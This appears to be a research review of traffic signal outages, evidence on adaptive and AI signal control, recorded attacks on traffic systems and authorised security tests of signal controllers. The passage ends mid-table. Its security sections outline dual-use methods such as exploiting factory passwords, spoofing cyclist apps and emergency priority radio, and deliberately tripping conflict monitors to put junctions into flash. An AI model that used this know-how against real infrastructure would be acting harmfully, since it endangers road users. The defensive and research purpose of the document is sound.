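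On the morning of 23 February 2026, traffic signals at the main junctions in Łódź, Poland, dropped to flashing amber. The deputy mayor, Tomasz Piotrowski, said that a server had gone down and that a restart was gradually bringing the signals back (Polsat News, *Chaos na skrzyżowaniach w Łodzi. Awaria paraliżuje miasto, powołano sztab kryzysowy*, 2026). The next day the system failed again at several junctions. The city then switched all its signals to fixed-time control as a precaution and set up a crisis team. Officials ruled out hacking, but Piotrowski did not yet know why the server had failed.

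A roadside controller that loses its central server can normally run a stored plan, so either the main junctions in Łódź had no such fallback on Monday or it did not start. The city ordered fixed-time control on Tuesday. Fixed-time control was slower for drivers but much safer than flashing amber at a busy junction, and it would have been the better automatic response on Monday morning. A learned controller running on central servers would be exposed to the same failure.

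In Park City, a ski town in Utah, traffic on the main road backed up for several miles in the hour after 5 p.m., even though the signals' fallback worked as designed. According to KPCW, the local radio station, the state transport department lost its connection to the town's adaptive signals, which then gave every direction equal time. Alfred Knotts, the town's transport planning manager, explained that one waiting car got the same priority as a heavy flow. Nobody faced an unsafe display. A stored plan for the evening peak would probably have avoided much of the delay, so cities need to keep their fallback plans up to date even if they rarely use them.

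heise online's *AI traffic lights in Hamm to work without AI in the afternoon* describes an AI system in the western German city that uses cameras to detect approaching cyclists and pedestrians and predicts their arrival so that they get the green first. After weeks of long evening queues and complaints from drivers, the city switched the signals to conventional control from 15:30 to 17:30. Delay to cars is a predictable result of a system built to favour pedestrians and cyclists, so whether it counts as a fault depends on what the city wanted from the system.

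### Signals that go dark

Traffic lights at a key junction in Wrocław, Poland, failed one morning in June 2026 and stayed off for about two hours. Lipiński, in *Drogowy armagedon we Wrocławiu*, reported delays of up to 40 minutes and no officers directing traffic. A wider power cut, like the one in San Francisco in December 2025, can knock out many signals at once.

Back-up batteries protect signals against short power cuts, but they can also fail. In February 2026, somebody reported a power cut with all bulbs out at a junction in Austin, Texas. According to the ticket, Austin 311's *Traffic Signal* (2026), the technician corrected a problem with the back-up battery system and took the junction out of flash mode. The battery fault seems to have put the signal out of normal service.

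Several signals can also fail at once. KRIS 6 News' *City works to restore traffic lights as multiple intersections experience outages* reports that signals across Corpus Christi, Texas, were flashing or dark on the same day. The city did not give a cause or repair time, and told drivers to treat each junction as a four-way stop.

### What adaptive and AI control does for delay

There are also reports of large time savings, usually from whoever bought or sold the system. In Chengdu, in south-western China, the traffic police put AI control on a 3.1 km corridor, Machao Road. OECD's *AI-Powered Traffic Lights Slash Congestion and Accidents in Chengdu*, which summarises Chinese news reports from February 2025, says that queues shortened by about 200 metres, travel speeds rose by up to 22% and the accident rate fell by 33.8%. It gives no measurement period or comparison road. The 22% figure is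 the best result, so the average gain in speed was presumably smaller.

Nobody can judge the accident figure without the underlying counts. If the road had 65 accidents before the change and 43 after, the fall would be 33.8%. At those numbers, chance alone would often produce a difference of about 10 between two equal periods, so a fall of 22 would be fairly good evidence that something had changed. A fall from 16 accidents to 11 is a similar percentage but would be very weak evidence.

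Shanghai has better evidence on speed. 杨 reports that the average speed at 360 junctions rose from 21.87 to 24.53 km/h after the police introduced their model, according to third-party navigation data. The trial began in March 2025, and the model had reached all 360 junctions by the end of December. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) gives the gain as 12.9%, the figure the police announced, though the two speeds imply 12.2%. Over a 500-metre approach, this saves a driver about 9 seconds. This before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed over the year, such as roadworks or new lane markings.

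The measured benefit of a new signal system can depend as much on the signals it replaces as on the system itself. Kamiński and Oskarbski report that the city of Łódź timed drives on three roads before and after their isolated signals joined the network. On a 5-km road with nine signals, the trip fell from 18 minutes to 8.5 and the number of stops from seven to two. The contractor's system-wide averages showed smaller gains, with travel time down 29% for private vehicles and 9.6% for public transport. Both sets of figures compare a modern, coordinated network with uncoordinated signals, so better fixed plans might have achieved part of the gain without adaptive control.

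American figures have similar weaknesses. NoTraffic estimates that the system it sells cuts rush-hour delay by up to 46% at some junctions in Tucson, Arizona, according to KGUN 9's *AI on the road*. For Pittsburgh's Surtrac, Mirjalili cites cuts of 25% in travel time and 40% in waiting, from a page published by Carnegie Mellon, which developed the system. The US Department of Transportation lists about 30% less time in traffic in San Anselmo, but only at a single junction.

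Google has estimated that Green Light, its advisory system, could cut stops by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by up to 10%. Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* describes early positive results from a pilot at five junctions in Seattle and sites in a dozen other cities. Google supplies the traffic data, the recommendation and the estimate of the benefit, so an independent check would need another source, such as roadside counts. Boston's programme has retimed or coordinated more than 100 junctions in 20 neighbourhoods, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. That many junctions would be enough for a proper trial if the city compared them with similar ones it had left alone.

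### Independent studies of crashes

The strongest evidence on safety comes from before-and-after studies of adaptive signals. These studies report a crash modification factor, which is the number of crashes with the new system divided by the number expected without it. A factor of 0.87 means 13% fewer crashes than expected. The expected number is hard to estimate because agencies often install these systems at junctions after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway (regression to the mean). Researchers correct for this with longer crash histories and with similar junctions that did not get the system.

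*Developing Crash Modification Factors for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (2021), a Texas A&M Transportation Institute study for the Federal Highway Administration, counted crashes within 250 feet (76 metres) of each junction it covered in three states.

| | Florida | Texas | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions with adaptive control | 45 | 25 | 68 |
| Comparison junctions | 42 | None | None |
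| Crash records | 2010–2016 | 2010–2017 | 2006–2013 |
| Years of data after installation | 1–2 | 5 | 1–2 |
| Change in all crashes | +4% (not significant) | 0% | −13.3% |
| Change in fatal and injury crashes | +3% (not significant) | +10.5% (not significant) | −35.8% |

Virginia's impressive results are uncertain because the state had no comparison junctions and 50 of its 68 sites had only one year of data after installation. The Florida study had the strongest design and found no benefit. Its results were consistent with anything from 8% fewer crashes to 17% more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

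Angle crashes, in which vehicles on crossing paths collide, are the type most relevant to signal safety. They fell by about 40% in Virginia. In Florida they rose by an estimated 24%, but the range ran from a 5% fall to a 61% rise. The Florida increase was statistically significant under a simpler method, but the team preferred the method that allowed for more uncertainty. The only significant change in Texas was a 44% fall in rear-end crashes.

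The team also calculated that adaptive control would repay its cost 25 times over even if crashes did not fall. That result depends on an assumed, not measured, fall in delay from 45 to 28 seconds per vehicle.

Other studies disagree in much the same way. *Estimating safety effects of adaptive signal control technology* (2018) found 13% fewer crashes and 36% fewer fatal and injury crashes at junctions with Surtrac or InSync, another commercial system. Results were similar for the two systems. *Crash modification factors for adaptive traffic signal control* (2020) used data from across Pennsylvania and found slightly more crashes in total but fewer that hurt people, though neither change was statistically significant. It also found no sign that the effect varied from year to year after installation.

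On this evidence, adaptive control probably does not make junctions much more dangerous, and it may make some safer. Surtrac is the closest of these systems to AI control, but none of the three studies covers a controller trained by reinforcement learning, so applying their results to learned controllers would be a guess.

### Why nobody knows the fault rate

The crash studies were possible because American states record crashes in a fairly consistent form. Few cities keep comparable records of signal faults. In Gurugram, Saini said crews repair cameras within four hours, but Hindustan Times found that the authority keeps no separate records of maintenance calls or minor breakdowns and has no data on average repair times. Officials said all 111 junctions were working, but the newspaper's reporters found one signal that was often out of service.

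Complaints are a poor measure of how often signals fail, because their number also depends on how busy the junction is, the time of day and whether people know whom to call. Gallegos reported the Denver fault to 311, the city's general helpline, but the transport department wants such calls to go to the police non-emergency line, so a count from either source would miss some reports. Complaints can also be put in the wrong category. Austin's ticket would be counted as a power cut based on the caller's description, but as a battery fault based on the technician's.

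AI incident databases don't fill the gap. The OECD's monitor labels the Chengdu story an "AI incident" because it links an AI system to a change in harm, even though the harm fell. A count of the monitor's incidents involving AI traffic lights would therefore include a reported success among the failures.

Even a complete list of faults must be divided by operating time to give a fault rate. The natural unit is the signal-hour, one signal operating for one hour, but cities have no agreed fault rate per signal-hour to compare themselves with. Suppose a city with 1,000 signals has 200 serious faults a year, or 0.2 per signal, and then tries AI control at one junction for 12 months without a serious fault. If the true rate under AI control were three a year, a year with no serious faults would still happen about 5% of the time, so the trial can't rule out a fault rate nearly 15 times the city's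 average. The planned trial at Petrie has this limit. Brisbane's plan for 37 junctions over six months would provide 18.5 signal-years, and a record with no serious faults would show a rate below about one per signal every six years.

A useful record would contain at least the following:

| Entry | What it would allow a city to do |
|---|---|
| Hours each signal spent under adaptive, fixed-time and manual control, flashing or dark | Calculate fault rates and compare types of control |
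| When each fault began, when staff learned of it and when they fixed it | Measure repair times and faults that nobody noticed |
| The conflict monitor's fault memory, with lamp voltages | Confirm or reject reports like the one in Denver |
| Regular checks of detectors against a count by hand, including bicycles | Find detectors that are slowly failing |
| Every change to software, settings or the table of permitted pairs | Trace a fault to an update |
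| What the AI requested and what the lamps showed | Separate a bad decision from broken equipment |
| Every human override, with the reason | Find junctions where staff no longer trust the system |
| Crashes and complaints, matched to the entries above | Link faults to harm |

Cities would also have to define a fault in the same way. They might differ on whether to count a junction that flashes for two minutes and recovers, a planned switch to fixed-time control, or an hour when a detector failed but the lights kept changing. Without shared definitions, a city that logs carefully could look worse than one that logs almost nothing.

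## Recorded attacks on traffic systems

An attacker can cause most of the same failures as a fault, and can also choose the junction and the time. Few attacks are known. They include one deliberate attack on signal timing, several on cameras and push buttons, and a wave of wire-cutting in Britain in 2026. These caused delay, expense and embarrassment, but no reported crashes.

### Los Angeles, 2006

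Two engineers who helped run the Los Angeles traffic signals, Gabriel Murillo and Kartik Patel, carried out the best-documented attack on working signals. They worked at the city's control room, the Automated Traffic Surveillance Center, and their union was in a pay dispute with the city. Automotive Fleet (2009), summarising the Los Angeles Times, reported that the city had tried to block access to the system during the strike. The two men still got in on 21 August 2006, a few hours before the union's action began.

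Accounts of what the engineers did differ. *Traffic engineers admit hacking* (Olivarez-Giles, 2008) reports that, according to prosecutors, they disconnected four signal control boxes. Automotive Fleet reported that they set extremely long reds on the busiest approaches. The second account fits better with the gridlock at the city's main airport and on the Glendale Freeway, which Gordon describes in the trade publication Intertraffic. Long reds are also bad but legal timing, which a conflict monitor does not detect.

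A rough example shows how so few junctions can cause so much congestion. A lane can discharge about 1,800 cars an hour while its light is green, so with green for a third of the time it can serve 600 an hour, enough for 550 arrivals. If long reds cut its capacity to 150 cars an hour, the queue grows by 400 cars an hour, or nearly 3 km of road at 7 metres per car.

Nobody reported an accident, but the signals took four days to restore. Chickowski reported in SC Magazine that Murillo had allegedly found a way to stop other managers from undoing the changes. That probably explains much of the delay, since technicians could have driven to four junctions in an afternoon.

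Both men pleaded guilty in November 2008 and later received two years' probation. iTnews' *Los Angeles engineers plead guilty to hacking traffic* reported no suggestion that the union knew of the plan. Patel also admitted the facts to the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists. Its decision, *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Kartik P. Patel* (2011), revoked his traffic engineer's licence but suspended the revocation, put him on probation for at least five years and ordered him to take an ethics course.

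### Washington's street cameras, 2017

In January 2017, days before the presidential inauguration, ransomware (software that makes a computer unusable until its owner pays) locked 126 computers connected to the Washington police department's street cameras. The news agency dpa reported that the attack affected 123 of the city's 187 outdoor cameras between 9 and 12 January, and Valley News reported that those cameras could not record for several days.

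The attackers wanted money and may not have cared what the computers were used for. They demanded about $60,800 in total, less than $500 per machine, and used a few of the machines to send malicious software to other victims. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Romanian Woman Pleads Guilty to Federal Charges in Hacking of Metropolitan Police* (2018) reports that they targeted up to 179,616 other computers, but does not explain how the group first got in.

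The police and the Secret Service restored the cameras before the ceremony, and investigators found no evidence of a threat to anyone's physical safety. Police in Bucharest arrested two Romanians that December. One of them, Eveline Cismaru, fled to Britain, where police caught her. She pleaded guilty in the United States in September 2018.

These cameras watched the streets for the police and did not control signals. But a signal system that gets its traffic counts through ordinary office-type computers could lose those counts in the same way, to criminals who were not targeting traffic equipment.

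### Crosswalk buttons, 2025

On 12 April 2025, pedestrians in three Silicon Valley cities pressed crossing buttons and heard fake voices of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Somebody had stopped at about 20 junctions and replaced the recordings over a short-range wireless link, according to WIRED's *The Dumbest Hack of the Year Exposed a Very Real Problem*, which drew on government emails and text messages. Similar tampering followed in Seattle and Denver.

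The intruder probably got into the buttons because cities had left the factory password in place. Schneier (2026) notes in *Palo Alto Crosswalk Signals Had Default Passwords* that Palo Alto had never changed it. The Mountain View Voice reported that the manufacturer, Polara, denied any breach of its own systems and said the culprits had used valid credentials.

KTVU's *Hacked crosswalk buttons play spoofed voices of tech billionaires* reports that Palo Alto found altered buttons at 12 downtown junctions, switched off the sound and confirmed that signal operation was otherwise unaffected. Both the prank and the city's response deprived blind and visually impaired pedestrians of the recordings they rely on to know which street they are crossing and when to wait.

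The messages were jokes, but a recording that wrongly told a blind pedestrian to cross would have been much more dangerous. The conflict monitor could not have detected it because it measures only the lamp circuits.

Polara withdrew its public app within 48 hours, then brought it back with stricter password rules, a limit on wrong guesses and an option to turn off the wireless link. Caltrans, which ran the altered buttons in Menlo Park, installed the new software at all its crossings. The police inquiry in Redwood City made no progress because the buttons keep no record of who uploads a recording. The city's contract had required its maintenance company to use "reasonable diligence and best judgment" but did not mention passwords or digital security.

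### Dutch speed cameras, 2025

On the evening of 17 July 2025, the Dutch public prosecution service disconnected its internal systems from the internet. The Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025) explains that the service had reason to think somebody had used a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a widely used product that lets staff log in to office systems. On 4 August the ministry confirmed the intrusion but said there was no sign that anyone had altered or taken data.

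"Dozens" of speed cameras that depended on those systems went offline along motorways and provincial roads, according to a local newspaper cited in Dutch News' *Speed cameras forced offline by prosecution service cyberattack* (2025). The cameras went offline because the defenders disconnected everything linked to the prosecution service. A spokesman said that nobody had hacked the cameras themselves. Suspicion for the attack fell on Russian hackers, though the minister does not name a culprit in the letters.

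All the systems were back online by the end of September, about ten weeks later, according to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026). The ministry set up an outside commission to investigate.

The effect on speeding is unknown. Security Management (2025) reports nearly 300,000 fewer recorded speeding offences from May to August than a year earlier. Mobile radar recorded about 100,000 more, so other equipment, mostly fixed cameras, must have recorded nearly 400,000 fewer. But the outage covered only about the last six weeks of that period, and the Government of the Netherlands (2025) had already reported falling numbers in June and attributed them to maintenance and equipment replacement.

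Another justice body faced the same decision but stayed online. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Impact strafrechtketen informatiebeveiliging OM* (2025) reports that the ministry's IT supplier was warned about the same flaw, fixed it and investigated. The supplier did not disconnect because that would have badly disrupted prisons and other clients. It found no sign of misuse in the systems behind the login page. A city that suspects an intruder in its traffic management centre has to make the same choice, and disconnecting causes much less disruption if every junction can run by itself.

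### Industrial controllers, 2026

In July 2026 the US Federal Transit Administration sent public transport operators a safety bulletin, *Transit Cybersecurity Events* (2026). It refers to recent attacks on transit agencies without naming any and passes on a federal warning about programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves.

CISA, the US cyber defence agency, published that warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), with the FBI and others in April and updated it on 22 July. The attackers looked for controllers connected directly to the internet. They disrupted operations and caused financial losses in water, energy and government services, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Federal Agencies Warn of Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploiting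 Internet-Facing Operational Technology Devices*.

The worst effects were on the water supply. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities told residents to boil their water and switched to manual operation. *California city declares a ‘state of emergency’ after cyberattack on computer systems* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that attackers reached water systems in at least seven states, and that water levels in Minnesota dropped sharply before backup systems started. The same article reports that Suisun City, a Californian city of 30,000, shut down its whole network in August after an attack. Its dispatchers had to take emergency calls through the county's centre, and nobody has publicly established who was responsible for the attack.

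None of these reports describes an attack on traffic signals, whose controllers are a different product, but they show that a state-linked group is willing to tamper with public equipment at small utilities as well as large ones. The Federal Transit Administration advises operators to take controllers off the public internet, use any physical switch that blocks remote changes, restrict who can reprogram the device, and keep tested backups of its program and settings. This advice would also suit signal cabinets, and a tested backup would have been useful in Los Angeles.

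### Cut wires in Britain, 2026

The attacks that have affected the most signals needed only a ladder and a pair of cutters. People calling themselves "Blade Runners" have been cutting the wires of detectors mounted above British traffic lights because they believe the devices are weapons that spread cancer and enable mass surveillance. Daily Baltic's *UK group damages hundreds of smart traffic lights* (2026) overstates the number of lights. The best count, from Cambridgeshire, is about 200 detectors at roughly 50 sites.

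The sources for the table are Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did this woman climb up to traffic lights to cut wires?* (2026), Lincolnshire County Council's *LCC condemns action after traffic light damage in Sleaford*, and Antena 3's *O nouă isterie în Marea Britanie*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's reporting.

| Place | Damage | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridgeshire | About 200 detectors at some 50 sites, mostly in Cambridge | Police appealed for help in finding a suspect in May |
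| Sleaford, Lincolnshire | 10 detectors at two sets of lights | Repairs cost about £8,000 |
| County Durham | Detectors at eight sets of lights | A pensioner faces trial |
| Ilfracombe, Devon | Wires at one set of lights, on 28 August | Police arrested a woman in her 60s and a man in his 70s, then bailed them |

When a detector fails, the signals usually fall back to fixed-time control. According to Warwickshire County Council's *Traffic camera vandalism*, this causes more delay and a less responsive service for pedestrians and cyclists, and the repairs then require roadworks. The BBC's *Vandals target city traffic light detector units* reports that Cambridgeshire put a typical repair at £250 and a new unit at up to £1,500. At those prices, repairing or replacing 200 detectors would cost between £50,000 and £300,000.

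The sabotage also affected a crossing outside a primary school in Histon, where sensors had allowed large groups of children to cross safely. A fixed crossing time may be too short for a slow group, so a fallback can make a crossing less safe even when it works as designed.

People also attack cameras that fine drivers or record number plates. The British campaign grew out of attacks on the cameras that enforce London's emission charge, according to 24ur's *Plezajo na semaforje in režejo žice senzorjev*. In Bellevue, near Seattle, vandals damaged four of eight new speed cameras within days of their installation in August 2026, according to KIRO 7's *Half of Bellevue’s new traffic speed cameras vandalized* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that somebody cut down and stole all eight number-plate readers in Winona, Minnesota. Yellow Vest protesters vandalised 60% of France's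 speed cameras, according to Badree's *How Speed Cameras Are Fighting Off Vandalism (And Bullets)* (2026).

Cities that add cameras to signals for AI control can expect some of this anger, whatever the cameras record. Susan Grant-Muller, a professor of transport technology at Leeds, told The Guardian that the British detectors record no faces or vehicle details, but such explanations have not stopped the cutting.

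### Insiders, passwords and shared suppliers

The Los Angeles case is the only one that clearly involved insiders and the only one known to have gridlocked a city's roads. Murillo and Patel already knew which junctions mattered and how to slow the repair, while an outsider who found the same system would have had to learn both.

The other intrusions relied on weak points that many organisations shared. Several cities used Polara's buttons, and the Citrix flaw affected two parts of the Dutch justice system and many other users. Peter Simm, whose company sells secure connections for roadside equipment, argued in Highways News' *Dutch Hack a wake-up call for UK transport cyber security* that Britain should worry because it shares so many road systems with the Netherlands. The intruders used office login software, so the case is weak evidence about road systems. Still, when many places share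 a supplier, attackers can reuse one discovery across them, and one repair can also work across them, as Caltrans's update did.

One explanation for the lack of crashes is that it is hard to cause them by attacking signals. Ben Waterson, a transport researcher at Southampton, told Gordon that he doubted a hacker could turn every light green. If one did, he expected many crashes in the first few minutes, after which drivers would ignore the lights and proceed with care. The conflict monitor supports his doubt, at least for an attacker who can't reach the cabinet.

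The other explanation for the absence of crashes is that none of these attackers seems to have wanted one. The engineers wanted leverage in a pay dispute, the Romanians wanted money, the button hackers wanted an audience, and the Blade Runners wanted the detectors gone. No known attacker has tried to defeat a conflict monitor on a public road, so the absence of crashes is weak evidence that the monitor would stop such an attempt.

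### Whether anyone has attacked the AI

Nobody in these cases tried to deceive an AI model, tamper with its training or take over a learned controller. The British sabotage comes closest. A social media account that promotes it calls the detectors "illegal AI hardware", according to Attack of the Fanboy, so some of the saboteurs do believe they are fighting AI. Most of what they cut was simpler. Grant-Muller said the basic technology dates from the late 1970s and registers only whether a vehicle or person is there and how long the queue is.

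Their method would work against real AI control, though, because a learned controller also depends on its detectors. The defence is to notice the loss of detector data quickly and switch to a stored plan.

Attackers used AI in 2025 to fake the billionaires' voices, according to HSToday's *IoT Devices Make Municipal Infrastructure an Easy Target for Cyberattackers*.

### What the record misses

People noticed most of these attacks because the attackers wanted attention or the damage was obvious. An intruder who only looked around, or who slightly lengthened the red light on one approach, might never appear in a list like this. Drivers would blame bad timing, and few cities keep logs that would reveal the tampering. The crosswalk buttons could not show who had changed them. HSToday adds that public agencies often cannot produce a complete inventory of their connected devices, so a city may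 have equipment it doesn't know to check.

Even a careful investigation leaves doubt. The Dutch minister approved the return of the prosecution service's systems with extra monitoring, on the grounds that misuse can never be entirely excluded. Super Express' *Awaria systemu sygnalizacji świetlnej w Łodzi* reports that officials ruled out hacking only "at this stage" after the signal failure in Łódź.

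Governments may also have gained access to traffic systems without using it. In February 2024, US agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had maintained access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The July 2026 update from CISA added guidance on finding malicious changes in reusable blocks of controller code, which suggests that intruders had left altered programs behind. Because a group saving its access for a crisis would cause no incidents until then, a decade without incidents does not show that traffic signals are free of intruders.

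Some possible attacks may not have happened yet. Researchers working with permission have taken control of signals in ways that no criminal is known to have used on the street. Software that picks phases live runs at so few junctions that an attacker would have had little reason to study it. At this stage, one would expect no attacks on learned controllers whether they are easy or hard to attack.

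## Authorised security tests of real signal equipment

Known attackers have caused long red lights, cut signal wires and faked the voice messages of crossing buttons. Security researchers have gone further, often with permission from the city or agency that owns the equipment. They have changed working signals over a network, made junctions respond to cyclists and ambulances that did not exist, and turned signals green in every direction on a laboratory bench. None of them reported conflicting greens on a street, but several of their methods could have caused long queues, including one that uses the conflict monitor.

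### A road agency in Michigan, 2014

A Michigan road agency with just under a hundred signals, mostly in urban areas, let a University of Michigan team test its signal network on condition that the agency not be named. Ghena and colleagues call their work the first public security evaluation of a traffic system in service. Austin, Texas, had evaluated its own signals in 2011 but kept the results confidential.

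The signals were spread over too large an area to link cheaply by cable, so the agency connected them by radio. The agency had not switched on encryption, and the equipment still had its factory passwords. From one point on the network, the team could send commands to any junction. The team then changed the lights at a working T-junction with the agency's cooperation.

The team could freeze the lights, speed up or slow down the sequence, and change how long each light lasted. It could not hold conflicting greens or cut the yellow below the monitor's minimum, because the monitor switched the junction to flash mode in either case. It could still turn every light red or make the greens very short. The team chose not to open the roadside cabinet, but noted that someone who did could remove the monitor.

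Ghena and colleagues expected staff to notice a junction stuck on red much sooner than slightly worse coordination across a whole city. They cite a Boston study estimating that retiming 60 junctions in one district could save $1.2 million a year, which gives a rough idea of how much worse timing might cost.

Most of the repairs the researchers recommended were simple. The radios already supported encryption, so the agency only had to turn it on. It could also replace factory passwords, block network traffic that the signals did not need, and install updates. Other repairs depended on the manufacturers, since the passwords on some of the equipment could not be changed. The controller's manufacturer had already fixed one serious flaw, but its update notes did not mention the fix, and the researchers learned of it only by asking. The company responded to their report by saying that it had followed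 the industry standard, and "it is that standard which does not include security". The paper doesn't record which repairs the agency made.

### How an intruder can use the fail-safe

A conflict monitor protects drivers by taking a junction out of normal service when it rejects a signal display. Anyone who can command the controller can therefore disable the junction by requesting such a display. Ghena and colleagues pointed out that an intruder can do this remotely, but that a reset requires a person at the cabinet.

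Suppose an intruder sets off all the monitors in a network of 100 signals within ten minutes. If a technician needs half an hour to drive to, check and reset each cabinet, the work takes 50 hours, or 12.5 hours for a team of four. Queues at the flashing junctions would slow the technicians' vans. An intruder who still had access could put each junction back into flash mode after the technician left.

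The agency can stop this by cutting the network connections, but junctions already flashing would stay that way. In Michigan, disconnecting would have caused little disruption, because each junction ran by itself and used the network mainly to report traffic conditions and receive changes. The disruption would be greater in a city with centrally controlled signals.

The monitor has to be reset at the cabinet so that somebody looks for the cause before the junction returns to normal. If control-room staff could reset it remotely after a conflict, an intruder in their network could do the same and try again. The on-site reset seems worth keeping even though it prolongs this kind of disruption, because a flashing junction is safer than one that keeps returning to a dangerous display.

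The monitor's independence limited the intruder to disruption. Some of the same researchers had studied a full-body scanner whose main software could override its electronic safety controls. A chance fault would rarely cause such an override, but an attacker could do it on purpose. A city that let its timing software, AI or otherwise, switch off the monitor's checks would create the same weakness.

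### Green in every direction, 2019

Ning and colleagues at Wayne State University in Detroit tested the monitor as well as the controller. They worked with a city that had 750 signalised junctions and used its test laboratory, where staff try out equipment on a mock-up of the street network. They also set up a second cabinet, of a different American type, in their own laboratory. They changed lights only on test equipment.

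The team's main method needed physical access to the cabinet. They changed the permitted signal combinations in both the monitor and the controller, neither of which required a password. The test lamps then showed green in every direction, and the monitor did not intervene.

An intruder could have got into the city's signal cabinets too easily. One standard key opened them all, traffic cameras covered only 275 of the 750 junctions, and nobody monitored the door alarms. Fixing these weaknesses is cheap compared with buying new signals. A city can fit different locks, send door alarms straight to someone on duty, and set an access code on the controller's front panel. This city's controllers supported such a code, but the city had not used it.

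A second method needed only remote access to the controller. It made the conflicting greens flicker without changing the monitor's record. The monitor did not trip, even though it has a check for repeated brief faults. The team thought drivers would probably see steady greens, given the distance and the daylight, but did not test this with drivers. A city can't fix the check by changing its own settings, so the manufacturer has to fix it.

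The remote method could be more serious, because an intruder could use it at many junctions without visiting any. It is also less certain, because it depends on one team's laboratory tests and an assumption about what drivers see.

The team also disabled the traffic program on controllers in the city's laboratory, as ransomware would. It calculated that the same flaw could affect 400 controllers on the city's streets. At one hour per repair, ten engineers would need a full working week to restore them, costing about $16,000 in wages. The signals would presumably flash until they were repaired, which would cost drivers far more than the wages.

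The researchers reported their findings to the city, which patched the vulnerable cabinets and notified neighbouring counties. The paper does not describe the patch, which may have closed the remote route into the controllers without changing the locks or the monitors. The team's most urgent advice to other agencies was to replace the factory login on two widely used controllers. It also asked manufacturers to stop offering the software that configures safety equipment on their public websites.

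### Cyclists who did not exist, 2020

Some Dutch signals give cyclists an earlier green if a phone app reports that they are approaching. Wesley Neelen and Rik van Duijn, of the security company Zolder, examined two such apps. Zolder's *Hacking the traffic light of the future* does not mention permission from a road authority, but the pair reported the flaws they found to both developers.

Both systems accepted reports of cyclists who were not there, and one of them served signals in ten municipalities. A false report shortened the wait for the bicycle green if other traffic was present, and turned the light green at once if the junction was empty. The testers could report as many false cyclists as they wanted from anywhere. They compared the effect on one signal to somebody constantly pressing its push button.

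This was a false-data attack, which sends a controller reports of nonexistent traffic without tampering with the device. The controller's rules still applied, so cars had a red light whenever bicycles had a green. Zolder rated the impact as "annoying" but added that annoyed road users are dangerous.

DutchNews.nl's *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* reports that the flaw may have affected over a hundred signals. Talking Traffic, a partnership of local authorities and app makers, agreed that the apps could not have caused green lights in more than one direction, and the apps went offline for repair. Neelen found no sign that an attacker could pretend to be an ambulance, which he thought would be more serious.

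One of the message standards lets senders sign their messages so that the receiving system can check where they came from, but the schemes did not use such protections properly. Even a signed message proves only which phone or account sent it, not that a cyclist is approaching the junction. A signal therefore also needs to check the app's reports against its own detectors, or at least limit how much an app can change.

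### Emergency priority by radio

Four years later, another Dutch researcher, Alwin Peppels, did imitate an emergency vehicle. He exploited KAR, a much older short-range radio system that Dutch ambulances, fire engines and buses have used since 2005 to request green lights. NOS's *Verouderde stoplichten in Nederland blijken relatief makkelijk te hacken* reports that he spent several years of his spare time building a device that could turn lights red or green at will. According to heise's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030*, the method works over long distances and on several junctions at once.

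Peppels presented his work at a conference in The Hague in October 2024, and the Dutch reports withheld the technical details. These reports call him an ethical hacker but mention no agreement with a road authority, so his test may not have been authorised in the way the Michigan test was.

heise reports a fear that an attacker could turn all the lights in a city green. The demonstration does not support this, at least for greens that conflict. NOS explains that when a priority vehicle gets a green, the other lights turn red. A false request could stop the cross traffic again and again, or delay a real ambulance on another road, but the signal still treats it as a request from an ordinary priority vehicle.

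Peppels told Dutch reporters that only a fundamental change to the system would fix the weakness. The replacement uses an internet connection instead of the radio, and the infrastructure ministry has left the work to provinces and municipalities. DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack* reports that newer signals are not affected, but that some older ones were not due for replacement for another six years. In February 2026 HSToday reported that the replacement was under way but unlikely to finish before 2030.

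The cost depends on whether the traffic lights themselves must be replaced. NOS reports that the new system works only if they are completely replaced, while heise reports that the receivers are often in separate boxes, so the lights can stay. Road authorities could switch off the old receivers sooner, but ambulances and buses would lose their priority at those junctions. For now the Dutch rely partly on deterrence, and the national cyber security centre has pointed out that hacking traffic lights is a crime and can endanger road users.

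The new system comes from the Talking Traffic programme, whose partnership was also responsible for the cycling apps. It will probably have flaws of its own, but an operator can take a faulty app offline and repair it, while a design flaw in a radio system may remain until someone has visited every cabinet.

Many American cities use pulses of infrared light to give emergency vehicles priority at signals. Hackaday's *Spoofing An Emergency Traffic Preemption Signal* (2026) describes how the hobbyist xssfox bought some of this equipment and got the receiver to accept a home-made signal in a bench test. The receiver accepted only precisely timed signals, and some installations also require a valid vehicle number. heise repeats as fact a claim that a popular pocket gadget can change real American signals, but Hackaday found no well-verified claims of this kind. At a real junction, a false request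 could also cause the yellow trap if the controller lacks the setting that prevents it.

### Six controllers in Florida

The Florida tests covered more manufacturers than the other tests. In *Mitigation of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities for Traffic Control Infrastructure*, Kourtellis, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested six controllers, each from a different manufacturer, for the state's transport department. They read the manuals, scanned the controllers for open services and known flaws, tried to overload them, and checked their logins and encryption. The procedure used free software and was simple enough for the department's technicians to repeat.

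The team found 20 vulnerabilities in the newest public software and compared them with those that an earlier project had found in older versions.

| Manufacturer | Older version | Newest public version | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Econolite | 6 | 3 | Fixed all three in a preview release, which the team checked |
| Swarco McCain | 3 | 1 | Acknowledged the report but sent no plan after two reminders |
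| Q-Free | 7 | 1 | Promised a fix by mid-2025 |
| Oriux | 5 | 5 | Replied after the deadline, with a date for only part of the work |
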